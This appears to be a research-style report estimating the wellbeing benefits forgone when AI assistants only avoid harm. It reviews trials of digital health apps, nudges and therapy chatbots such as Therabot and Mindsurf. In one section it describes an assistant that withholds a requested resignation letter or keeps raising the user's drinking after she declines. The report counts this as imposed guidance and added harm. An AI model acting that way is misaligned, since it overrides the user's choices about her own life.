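# Wellbeing benefits forgone when AI assistants only avoid harming their users

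## What a harm floor leaves out, and how to count it

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for almost any task, including many that touch on how their lives are going. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month. Developers have to decide what an assistant owes its users. A modest answer is a harm floor, a rule that the assistant must not leave its user worse off than some set level but has no duty to make the user better off.

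Medical ethics has long distinguished non-maleficence, the duty to refrain from harm, from beneficence, the duty to promote someone's welfare. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a governance framework for humanlike AI, applies both duties to chatbots and counts practical help and recognition among the things beneficence requires. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* draws a similar distinction between wellbeing as the objective of a public project and wellbeing as a constraint on a project with another objective, such as a requirement not to cause damage that lowers it. A harm floor treats the user's wellbeing as a constraint in this way.

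A floor-only assistant answers what it is asked, and its only duty toward the user's wellbeing is to avoid harming them. It can still be very useful. Someone who asks it how to sleep better gets a good answer, but the assistant never raises the subject itself. *Position* (2026), a position paper on language models and wellbeing, describes many assistants in roughly this way, saying that they comply unless a safety rule prevents it and avoid unsolicited advice. How well this description fits current products is an empirical question.

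An assistant that only avoids harm lacks proactive goods, which are benefits an assistant offers beyond the literal request. Four of them matter here. Coaching is repeated practice with feedback toward a goal the user has. Support for behaviour change means plans, reminders and tracking for a particular habit, such as drinking less. Prompting toward help means suggesting a doctor, a therapist or a helpline to someone who has not asked for one. Challenging a self-destructive plan means telling the user that the plan looks likely to harm them, and why. The forgone benefit is the wellbeing users would have gained from these goods, minus both the wellbeing they gain anyway from an assistant that only avoids harm and any harm the goods add.

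### One user, three replies

Suppose a woman has slept badly for two months and is drinking a little more each week. She asks an AI assistant to help her draft a resignation letter and mentions both in passing.

A floor-only assistant writes the user a courteous resignation letter that is clear about the notice period. Whether it has kept to its floor depends on the baseline for measuring harm. She is no worse off than she would have been without the assistant, because she could have written the letter herself. But she may be worse off than she was before she opened the app, if the letter speeds her out of a job she needed. The first baseline is more workable, because the second would make the assistant answerable for every choice it helps someone carry out. By the first baseline, the assistant has done nothing wrong, even though she has received none of the four goods.

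Now suppose the assistant writes the same letter, in full, and adds two sentences noting that she mentioned the sleep and the drinking, and asking whether she would like to think through the timing before she sends anything. Or it offers a short plan for the sleep, or points out that a doctor can help with both problems. She can ignore all this in about five seconds. The job may well be what keeps her awake, and resigning may well be the best thing she could do. The assistant cannot tell from one message, so it is better to ask her than to judge her decision.

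An assistant can also keep pressing, either by holding the letter back until she has talked about the drinking or by writing it and then bringing up the drinking in every later message, although she has said no. This approach has greater drawbacks. Heavy-handed guidance can trigger reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, and *Position* notes that it can also lower engagement. She may stop mentioning such things. The assistant may also have misjudged her, and *Situating Vulnerability* lists being labelled, restricted or surveilled among the burdens of such a mistake. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should act as fiduciaries, bound to serve the user's best interests as a lawyer is bound to serve a client's. It still grants that such an agent may sometimes act against what the user says she wants, and that reading the duty too strictly would impede her freedom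 of action.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, to bring her immediate actions into line with her own longer-term goals, from guidance that someone else imposes on her. An assistant that adds one offer to the letter is asking for authorisation. If it keeps pressing after she says no, it is imposing guidance. The best way to judge the forgone benefit is therefore to compare the letter alone with the letter plus one offer, and to count any further pressing separately as added harm.

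### How to read a trial

To learn whether the offer did this woman any good, we would have to run the same evening twice, once with the offer and once without, and compare how she is doing some months later. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023) defines the effect of a treatment on a person as Y(1) − Y(0), the person's outcome with the treatment minus their outcome without it, but nobody can ever observe both outcomes for the same person.

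Comparing her with herself at an earlier date does not solve the problem. Harrer and colleagues point out that about a third of untreated cases of depression remit within six months, so many people who start using a wellbeing app at a low point will feel better within months whatever the app did. A randomised trial solves the problem for groups. Researchers assign people by chance to an intervention or a comparison group, which makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. The comparison group then shows what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups at the same date, not the change in the treated group since the start.

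A trial's measured effect depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. A waitlist control group gets nothing until the trial ends, while an active control group gets another activity of similar length and attention. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants (*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, 2024). They found an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of scores between people) against waitlists, but 0.63 against the care patients would ordinarily receive. People given therapy seem to have improved about equally in both sets of trials, but people on waitlists improved less than people receiving ordinary care. One explanation is that they put off trying to change until their turn came. Waitlists inflate the effect enough that results from waitlist trials should never be compared directly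 with results from active-control trials.

For online programmes the gap is about as large in SD, but much larger as a share of the effect. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* (Gordon, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 147 trials of digital programmes that teach skills such as mindfulness and acceptance of difficult feelings. Wellbeing rose by 0.44 SD against inactive controls, mostly waitlists, and by 0.15 SD against active ones.

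People drop out of programmes, and those who stay are likely to differ from those who leave, perhaps because they were more motivated or less ill. Comparing only the people who finished would therefore undo the randomisation. The usual remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which McCoy (2017), in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials*, defines as analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received. This estimates the effect of being offered the programme, which is different from the effect of using it. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* recommends that researchers who test internet programmes decide in advance which effect they want to estimate and how their analysis will handle people who stop partway.

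The other feature is follow-up, the measurements that researchers take after the programme ends. In the trials that Gordon and colleagues pooled, the wellbeing effect against all controls was 0.36 SD at the end of the programme and 0.18 SD within the next three months. Between three and six months it was 0.12 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Against active controls, it had shrunk to 0.02 SD within three months. Fewer trials included these later measurements, so the decline is less certain than it looks, but the benefit measured at the end of a programme is still a poor guide to the benefit over the following year.

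### What 0.2 standard deviations means

Trials measure wellbeing on different scales, so researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Gordon and colleagues took 0.20 SD as the smallest effect that matters.

An effect of 0.2 SD can be converted to points on the 0-to-10 scale that surveys use to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2025), in *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?*, take the standard deviation of the answers to be about 2 points, and *Inequality of wellbeing* puts it at 2.3 for the world as a whole before COVID-19. An effect of 0.2 SD is then about 0.4 points. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (World Wellbeing Movement, 2026) gives an average drop of 0.7 points for people who become unemployed or widowed, and calls the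 UK's fall of 0.2 points since 2019 "quite substantial". So a gain of 0.2 SD is a little over half the size of the average drop from losing a job, and would be well worth having for an ordinary person if it lasted.

A gain of 0.2 SD is also hard for the person who gets it to notice. If scores follow the usual bell curve, it moves someone from the middle of the population to ahead of 58% of it. Because 0.2 SD is an average, it could mean that everyone gained 0.4 points, or that one person in five gained 2 points and the rest gained nothing. The conversion to points is also rough. Many trials measure symptoms of depression or stress rather than life satisfaction, and people recruited because they are struggling may differ less from one another than the general public does, in which case 0.2 SD is fewer points.

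By the usual calculation, a trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The median trial in the review by Gordon and colleagues had 99 participants in total. A single trial of that size can reliably detect only effects above half a standard deviation, so a null result from one is weak evidence about whether an offer like the one to the sleepless user would help.

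### Counting the forgone benefit

An effect per person still has to become a total. The sum is:

**Forgone benefit = users × share with an occasion × share who take up the offer × (effect with the offer − effect under the floor) × duration − added harm**

An occasion is a conversation in which a proactive good would be relevant, such as the one in which the sleepless user mentioned her drinking. The two effects are in SD and the duration is in years, so the answer is in SD-years. One SD-year is one person better off by one SD for one year.

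Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant has 1,000 users, 100 of them (10%) have an occasion, and 40 of those (40%) take up the offer. Each of the 40 ends up 0.2 SD better off than under the floor, and the gain lasts half a year. The total is 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4 SD-years, before subtracting any harm. Economists who work on wellbeing often use another unit, the WELLBY. *The WELLBY*, from the Happier Lives Institute, defines it as one point on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. If one SD is 2 points on that scale, 4 SD-years is about 8 WELLBYs. Each of the 40 who accepted feels 0.4 points better for half a year. Averaged over all 1,000 users, the gain is equivalent to each person feeling one point better for about three days.

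The harm term can cancel this gain quite easily, depending on who sees the offer. If only the 100 people with an occasion see it, the 60 who decline would each have to lose about 0.13 SD over the same half year to cancel the gain, which seems a lot for one unwanted question. If the assistant makes the offer to all 1,000 users, a loss of 0.008 SD among the 960 who did not benefit is enough. The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), calls such a figure a switching value, the point at which a changed assumption makes an option no longer worth its cost. No ordinary trial could detect a loss of 0.008 SD, because that would take more than 200,000 people in each group. Anyone checking whether an assistant mildly annoys nearly everyone will have to look for other signs, such as users switching the feature off.

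Uptake is easy to count twice. Suppose researchers run a trial on the 100 people with an occasion, make the offer to a randomly chosen half, and analyse everyone as assigned. If 40% of those offered accept and gain 0.2 SD, the trial will show an average effect of 0.08 SD, because the average includes the people who declined. The loss is then 100 × 0.08 × 0.5, which is 4 SD-years as before. Multiplying by 40% again would give 1.6 and understate the loss by more than half. The share with an occasion can also be counted twice if the trial enrolled people without one.

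Assumptions about duration cause errors in the opposite direction. The sum above is based on a steady gain that ends after six months. If the gain instead starts at 0.2 SD and declines evenly to zero over those six months, the total is 2 SD-years. Under the Treasury's wellbeing guidance, analysts should estimate when effects occur because people adapt to many changes in their lives.

The effect under the floor is the term most likely to be estimated wrongly. Someone with a floor-only assistant can still ask it about sleep, alcohol or whether to resign, and get an answer, so this effect should not be assumed to be zero. Using a waitlist trial's result in effect sets it to zero and counts the whole benefit of a coaching programme as forgone. The Green Book similarly requires analysts of public projects to compare every option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements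 continue. Here business as usual is an assistant that gives advice to anyone who asks. Suppose the 0.2 SD in the invented example had come from a waitlist trial, and the same 40 people would have gained 0.15 SD by putting their own questions to a floor-only assistant. The offer would then add only 0.05 SD, and the forgone benefit would fall from 4 SD-years to 1.

The value of the offer to the sleepless user depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have come back the following week to ask about her sleep, the offer brings that conversation forward by a few days. If she would never have asked, then without the offer she misses any benefit the conversation could have brought. To measure this directly, a trial would give two groups the same assistant, free to answer any question, but have it make the unrequested offer to only one group.

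## Pooled trials of digital health programmes and nudges

Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of software meant to help people walk more, stop smoking or feel less depressed. Most of this software records what people do, sends prewritten messages or takes users through a fixed course of exercises, so it is very different from ChatGPT. These trials are still the largest body of evidence on the effects of software-delivered coaching and support for behaviour change. A meta-analysis pools such trials by averaging their effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

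The programmes share a few techniques. In goal setting, the user picks a target, such as 8,000 steps a day. Self-monitoring means keeping a record, by hand or with a wearable device. Feedback compares the record with the target. Timed prompts are short messages sent when the user could act on them, such as a suggestion to walk after a long spell of sitting.

It is hard to tell which of these produces the benefit. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, looked for 34 techniques in 169 trials of mental health apps with 41,807 participants. Groups whose app included goal setting improved by 0.27 SD more on depression than groups without it, and the difference for self-monitoring was 0.24 SD. These figures don't isolate the effects of the techniques. Over half of the groups without goal setting were control groups,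 and most of those had no app at all. The average app also combined about seven techniques, so the figure for goal setting includes the effects of the other techniques used with it.

### Walking, smoking and drinking

The broadest summary for physical activity is *A systematic umbrella review and meta-meta-analysis of eHealth and mHealth interventions* (Singh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 47 earlier meta-analyses covering 507 trials and 206,873 people. Digital programmes added 1,329 steps a day (0.46 SD), or about a kilometre of walking. The gain was larger for people who were overweight (2,185 steps) than for the general population (1,007), and programmes using only a phone app added 911. Singh and colleagues rated more than half of the 47 meta-analyses as critically low in quality, so the averages may be unreliable.

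Newer reviews of older adults differ on the size of the gain. *Physical activity interventions for older adults* (2026), an overview of earlier reviews, cites a meta-analysis in which wearables added 1,297 steps a day. *Effects of digital multimodal interventions on objectively measured physical activity* (2026) reports a gain of 382 steps from digital programmes that monitored activity with devices.

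Part of the gain probably fades after the programme ends. Singh and colleagues found a gain of 752 steps a day at follow-up, but it came from five trials with 486 people and was not statistically significant. In *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function* (2025), another review of older adults, the effect on steps fell from 0.58 SD at the end of the programme to 0.23 SD shortly afterwards. But Singh and colleagues found no such decline in total physical activity, where the effect was 0.28 SD at the end of the programme and 0.29 SD at follow-up, the latter based on 25 trials.

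The largest effect in the review was on sleep. Digital programmes reduced insomnia severity by 0.90 SD across 59 trials, so the sleepless user in the earlier example has a problem that software can treat unusually well.

Text messages have a better record than apps in helping people quit smoking. *Smoking cessation in adolescents and effective strategies* (2026), a position paper, cites a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 27,240 people aged 30 or under. Those who got a text-message programme were 1.51 times as likely to quit as those in inactive control groups. If 5 in 100 would have quit anyway, the programme raises that to 7 or 8, which converts to roughly 0.24 SD. The advantage shrank over time but remained at six months. Apps had no clear effect, although the trials were few and weak.

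The results for vaping are similar. *Interventions for quitting vaping* (2025) pooled two trials with 4,091 people. Six months later or more, 29 in 100 people who got text messages had quit, compared with 22 in 100 who got little or no support. This difference is about 0.20 SD, and the whole benefit goes to the seven in every 100 people who quit because of the messages.

Quit rates also depend on whether smokers' own reports are checked. *Effectiveness and Adherence of Standalone Digital Tobacco Cessation Modalities* (2025) lists results for 2,738 smokers in text-message programmes, of whom 237 reported six months without smoking. Biochemical tests confirmed this for only 138.

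The evidence on alcohol is the most useful for judging a floor-only assistant, because some of the trials compared coaching with plain information. Chen, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *App-based skills training to reduce problem drinking among adult internet help-seekers*, recruited 576 Swedish adults through advertisements shown to people who searched for help with drinking. Half got TeleCoach, an app with personalised feedback and training in how to avoid relapse and handle emotions. The other half got an app that only gave information. Participants averaged 28 drinks a week at the start. Six weeks later both groups were drinking about 11 fewer, and the reduction lasted until the trial ended at 26 weeks. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of about 2.6 drinks a week (0.24 SD), but they found no significant difference between the groups.

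People tend to search for help at a low point, so some of the fall in drinking would probably have happened without either app. Some may also have come from the information. The trial showed no sign of a further benefit from the skills training.

The same app had done better in an earlier trial that Chen and colleagues describe. Its participants were university students who drank too much but were not looking for help, and the control group only filled in questionnaires. Students given TeleCoach had nearly twice the odds of cutting down to moderate drinking. So the app may help people who would otherwise get nothing, but add little for people already reading about how to cut down.

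A larger British trial tested Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, against a link to the National Health Service's advice webpage. According to *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less*, people offered the app drank two units a week less than the comparison group, a difference of a little under a pint of ordinary beer. This result comes from a secondary analysis that estimated missing answers from the available data. According to *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, the main planned analysis instead assumed that everyone who stopped replying was still drinking as much as at the start, which pulls any difference toward zero.

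### Depression and anxiety

*Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (Bell, Linardon and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of apps that people use without a therapist. Publicly available apps reduced symptoms by 0.33 SD compared with control groups. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, one SD is often about 5 points, so this would be a drop of between 1 and 2 points. Apps unavailable to the public had an effect of 0.45 SD, though the difference could be due to chance.

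The effects behind the average vary widely. Bell and colleagues give an effect of 0.05 SD for the meditation app Calm, in a trial with 263 adults who had trouble sleeping. For ZeroPhobia, a course of treatment for phobias, the effect was 0.97 SD. In *Effects of perinatal mobile apps for couples on psychosocial and parenting outcomes*, Ttito-Paricahua, Magallanes-Corimanya and colleagues (2025) pooled two trials of apps for new parents, with 577 parents, and found an effect on postnatal depression of zero to two decimal places.

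Scripted chatbots deliver similar material as a conversation. They follow decision trees or match keywords, and cannot write anything new. Many teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimate that scripted chatbots reduce depression by 0.27 SD, or a little over 1 point on the PHQ-9, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 0.5 SD. Their estimate for anxiety was 0.15 SD, which was not statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) reports a larger effect on depression, 0.40 SD, and almost none on anxiety.

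Most of these chatbot trials are short. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists 14 studies in which people used a chatbot for one to eight weeks. The best known of these tested Woebot, an early CBT chatbot, with 70 American students over two weeks. Depression among those who used Woebot fell by 0.44 SD relative to the control group, but their anxiety did not.

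### eMPower, with and without a human

*Effect of a digital intervention on mental health symptoms in adults* (Johnson, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent trials. It recruited 825 adults with a long-term illness, such as liver disease or heart failure, from 13 countries, and most were in Canada. The programme, eMPower, offered videos of gentle exercise, breathing and meditation, a psychologist's course in coping skills, and education about the person's illness. One group used only the programme for 12 weeks. A second group also got a weekly phone call of up to 15 minutes from a non-clinician with two days' training. The third group was on a waitlist and received a motivational quotation by email each week.

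The researchers measured anxiety and depression together on the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 42. The average score at the start was 13.5 (SD 6.5). After 12 weeks, people who got the programme and phone calls scored 2.9 points (about 0.45 SD) better than the waitlist group, and people who got the programme alone scored 2.6 points (about 0.40 SD) better. Both differences exceed the 1.5 to 1.7 points that Johnson and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Fatigue improved more, by 8.4 points on an 84-point scale among those who got calls.

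About a third of the gap on the main scale came from the waitlist group getting worse, from 13.2 to 14.2. On a separate measure of mental quality of life, the waitlist group improved by about 5 points with no programme, and the group with calls improved by about 9. The estimated effect was 3 points.

Final scores were missing for 54 of the 276 people given the programme with calls and 61 of the 275 given it without, but only 15 of the 274 on the waitlist. If the programme was not helping the people who dropped out, the result is too favourable. Johnson and colleagues describe their analysis as intention-to-treat, but the headline figure leaves out everyone who gave no final answers. When they used each missing person's last available score instead, the effect with calls fell from 2.9 points to 2.4. That is reassuring, but people may have got worse after dropping out, which this method would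 not detect.

The phone calls made no detectable difference. This is probably the trial's most encouraging result for anyone hoping that software can do this on its own, but the researchers had not designed the trial to show that the two versions were equivalent. Other evidence suggests some benefit from human support. *The impact of technology systems and level of support* (2023) found an effect on depression of 0.28 SD for digital programmes used alone and 0.43 SD for those with some professional support. Those figures compare different trials, so the supported programmes may also have differed in other ways. The eMPower calls were also short, and everyone in that group got them whether or not they were struggling.

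### A single prompt, randomised many times

A micro-randomised trial can show whether a particular message had any effect, which a trial of a whole programme cannot. Each time the app could send a person a prompt, the trial randomly decides whether it does, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person only once. Researchers then compare what people do after moments with and without a prompt.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, is the standard example. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a trial in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's situation. It sent nothing if the tracker showed that the person was already walking. This allowed up to 7,770 random choices across the group, which is why such a small trial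 could detect the effect of one message.

A suggestion raised the average step count by 24% compared with no suggestion, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial. The 24% applies to the steps people take shortly after a suggestion, not to the whole day's steps. If someone would otherwise have taken 250 steps in the next half hour, a suggestion adds 60. Five suggestions add 300 over a day if each one works and the person does not walk less later.

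The effect was strongest near the beginning of the six weeks and then weakened. The same protocol describes a student trial of motivational text messages in which the gain also faded. One explanation is habituation, where people stop noticing a message they have seen many times. Another is that people take the easiest walks first. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (2022) sets out the design of a successor, HeartSteps II, which uses the same method for a full year, long enough to see whether any effect remains once the novelty has gone.

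Better-written messages may not be enough to stop the effects of these programmes from fading. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write daily messages tailored to each person's circumstances. People rated these higher than standard messages, but the changes in motivation over the month were small and noisy, and only 54 of the 93 people who enrolled took an active part. Song and colleagues also mention an older app, MyBehavior, whose users kept walking an extra ten minutes a day, so effects tend to fade but don't always.

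### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or making any of them much more expensive or difficult to choose. Reminders, simpler letters and default settings are all nudges. They are relevant here because one unrequested sentence from an assistant is more like a nudge than a 12-week programme.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 SD. That would make the average nudge about as effective as eMPower, which is hard to believe. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Their correction, which estimates how many studies with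 disappointing results are missing and what they would have shown, reduced the average effect to 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Effects still varied considerably between studies, so some nudges may work even though the average effect is close to zero.

Statistical corrections for publication bias rely on assumptions about unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided those assumptions by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, whatever the result. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. In trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse because their results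 reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges.

A rise of 1.4 points from that base converts to about 0.05 SD, close to the corrected figure of 0.04 from Maier and colleagues. The two teams used different data and methods, so their agreement is good evidence that the typical nudge has an effect of about this size. This small effect is still worth having where a message costs almost nothing, since 1.4 points across a million people is 14,000 people.

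*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports a megastudy, which tests many ideas at once on the same population with the same outcome. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and the team tested them on 61,293 people. While they ran, 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one paid people a tiny bonus for coming back after a missed workout. After the four weeks, only 8% of the programmes still had a measurable effect. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

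### Why effects shrink in mass use

Selective publication distorts the evidence on digital health too, though less severely. In the 2026 review of older adults that found 382 extra steps, the programmes at first seemed to add 35 minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise. After the review added estimates for small trials with poor results that appeared to be missing, the gain fell to 20 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. A similar correction in an earlier review, *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* (2021), reduced the improvement among app users from 0.62 to 0.52 SD.

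Waitlists also inflate results. Kraiss and colleagues counted 60 waitlists among 167 comparison groups, more than any other type. In the review by Gordon and colleagues, the effect on wellbeing against active controls was about a third of the effect against inactive ones. If the same ratio held for eMPower without phone calls, its 2.6-point effect would shrink to about 0.9 points, or 0.14 SD. But the ratio varies. In *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* (2024), mindfulness apps reduced depression by 0.36 SD against no treatment and by 0.27 SD against an active control, though on very weak evidence. For chatbots, the drop may be steeper. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) reports an effect on students' depression of 0.41 SD against inactive or minimal controls. There was no reliable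 difference when the control group also had a program to converse with, but only two comparisons were available.

Dropout averaged 28% in the app groups of the trials that Kraiss and colleagues pooled. It is worse outside trials, where no researcher sends reminders. In one study listed by Im and Woo, 33% of ordinary users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, remained after two weeks. If a third of people stay long enough to benefit and the rest gain nothing, an effect of 0.3 SD among those who stay averages 0.1 SD across everyone who starts.

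Another limitation is that the participants were volunteers. Of 1,620 people who began to enrol in eMPower, 363 never finished the first questionnaires and 229 did not turn up to an orientation session. Those who remained had shown that they would complete tasks for the sake of their health. The Drink Less trial accepted only people who wanted to drink less and were willing to use an app to do it. Results from such people are weak evidence about someone who mentions her drinking in passing while asking an AI assistant for help with a letter.

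These discounts overlap, so multiplying them all together would be wrong. For example, only the extra dropout in ordinary use should reduce an intention-to-treat result further.

### What carries over to an assistant

The results for treating insomnia and depression should carry over in part, because an assistant can deliver a structured course to a user who wants one. But they come from programmes with weeks of exercises, so they don't cover a general remark about sleep in a chat. The value of an offer like the one made to the sleepless user therefore depends mostly on whether she accepts it and keeps doing the exercises.

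The step-count results transfer poorly to AI assistants because the feedback depends on wearables, which measure walking without any effort from the user. An assistant with no access to a tracker has to ask people what they did, and many will stop answering. An assistant that responds only when a user opens it also cannot time its prompts the way HeartSteps did, but it has the advantage that the user has often just raised the subject. The finding that prompts lose their effect over time is probably safer to apply, and it favours a single well-placed offer over a reminder in every conversation.

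TeleCoach makes the most relevant comparison for estimating the forgone benefit. Its information app did roughly what an assistant that only avoids harm does when someone asks how to drink less, and the training had no detectable additional benefit. For users who already ask about a problem, the forgone benefit of coaching may therefore be close to zero, at least for alcohol. The sleepless user is more like the students in the earlier trial, who were not looking for help and did better with the app than with questionnaires alone. If she would never ask about her drinking, the waitlist trials are more relevant to her than to most people.

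The government trials are a better guide than the academic ones to how many such users would act on an unrequested suggestion, because they tested brief messages on people who had not volunteered for anything, and they include the trials that failed. A reasonable first guess is that a single sentence would lead an extra one or two people in 100 to act. A conversation might work better than a letter, because the user can reply and the assistant can adapt what it offers, but none of the nudge trials tested that.

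## Trials of chatbots built for coaching and mental health

Older trials tested scripted chatbots. Newer purpose-built chatbots, which researchers call generative chatbots, use language models to write a fresh reply to whatever the user types. Many also set exercises, ask about the user's mood and start conversations, which a floor-only assistant never does. Trials of these chatbots show how much good software can do when its developers set out to help, but they are less direct evidence on the forgone benefit because most compared the chatbot with no treatment.

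### People in distress

The first such trial, published in 2025, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All of them had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and half joined a waitlist.

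Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports depression scores from this trial and a later one. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waitlist. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot's benefit was therefore about 3.5 points, which is large for a chatbot.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, says the results are comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial can't support that comparison, because nobody in it received cognitive therapy. People on the waitlist also improved, by more than half as much as people given Therabot.

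Two other features of the trial make it a best case. Users spent about six hours with Therabot, which Jacobson equates to eight therapy sessions, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports an average of 260 messages. Few people use a wellbeing app that much. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that clinicians also monitored the chatbot's responses, which would be very expensive with millions of users.

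A much larger trial tested Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines a generative chatbot with a mood diary, recorded exercises and self-assessments. The chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and directs people to the exercises. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women through Facebook and Instagram. The women were aged 18 to 50, had low or middle incomes and showed at least mild distress on a screening questionnaire. Half got the app free immediately, and the other half had to wait six months. The Agency Fund, a charitable funder, paid for the study, and the researchers declared no financial interest in the app.

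Over six months, access to Mindsurf improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing by 0.29 SD. In the app group, 50% of women had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% in the control group. Severe depression was also 2.7 percentage points less common with the app, so there was no sign that the chatbot had made the most distressed women worse. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work.

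These figures average over everyone offered the app, including the 13% who never downloaded it. A gain of 0.29 SD for half a year is about 0.15 SD-years for each woman offered the app. Six months of the app costs about $6 at the company's price of roughly a dollar a month. Angelucci and colleagues calculate that the benefits are about 400 times the cost, but almost all of that comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000. The benefits are about six times the cost if they include only the work that women no longer missed.

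The most surprising result is how long the benefit lasted. Of the women offered the app, 82% used it in the first week, 36% after two months and 10% by the end. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, gives a figure of 22% after three months. Total use averaged about four hours. Yet the effect on mental health was 0.30 SD after one month and still 0.25 SD after six. Gordon and colleagues also reviewed digital programmes, but in those most of the effect on wellbeing had gone within six months.

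To test whether continued use mattered, the researchers chose half of the app group at random after three months to keep full access for another three, while the rest kept only the mood diary. Women with the extension used the app for 68 minutes longer in total, but their mental health was no better. Angelucci and colleagues think the women had by then picked up the habits that help. Six months after the start, women offered the app were more likely to keep a sleep routine, do breathing exercises and write down their thoughts. If the researchers are right, a good assistant could help someone a great deal in a month, even if she rarely used it afterwards.

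Women with the app were also about 5 percentage points, or 35%, more likely to have seen a human therapist in the past month, and the increase was concentrated among women with moderate or severe distress. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app, so its referral feature can't be the main reason. Perhaps feeling a little better made it easier to book an appointment. The extra therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

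Before the results came out, 126 economists, mental health experts and others forecast them, and the experts expected an effect of only 0.12 or 0.13 SD. The actual effect was more than twice that size, which is reason for some suspicion. The women reported all the mental health outcomes themselves, and those who received a free app may have wanted to be positive about it. The researchers tested for this by telling a randomly chosen group what they hoped to show, and this did not increase the effects. A bigger limitation here is that the control group got no substitute for the app. The trial therefore can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the exercises, or show how much the women would have gained from discussing their problems with ChatGPT.

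A third trial compared a chatbot called Kai with a real alternative, group therapy. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the trial assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to one of three groups for 12 weeks. Some used Kai through ordinary messaging apps, some attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with licensed psychologists, and some joined a waitlist. Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did. It also raised wellbeing and life satisfaction more, and those gains were still present three months later, although many students had stopped responding by then.

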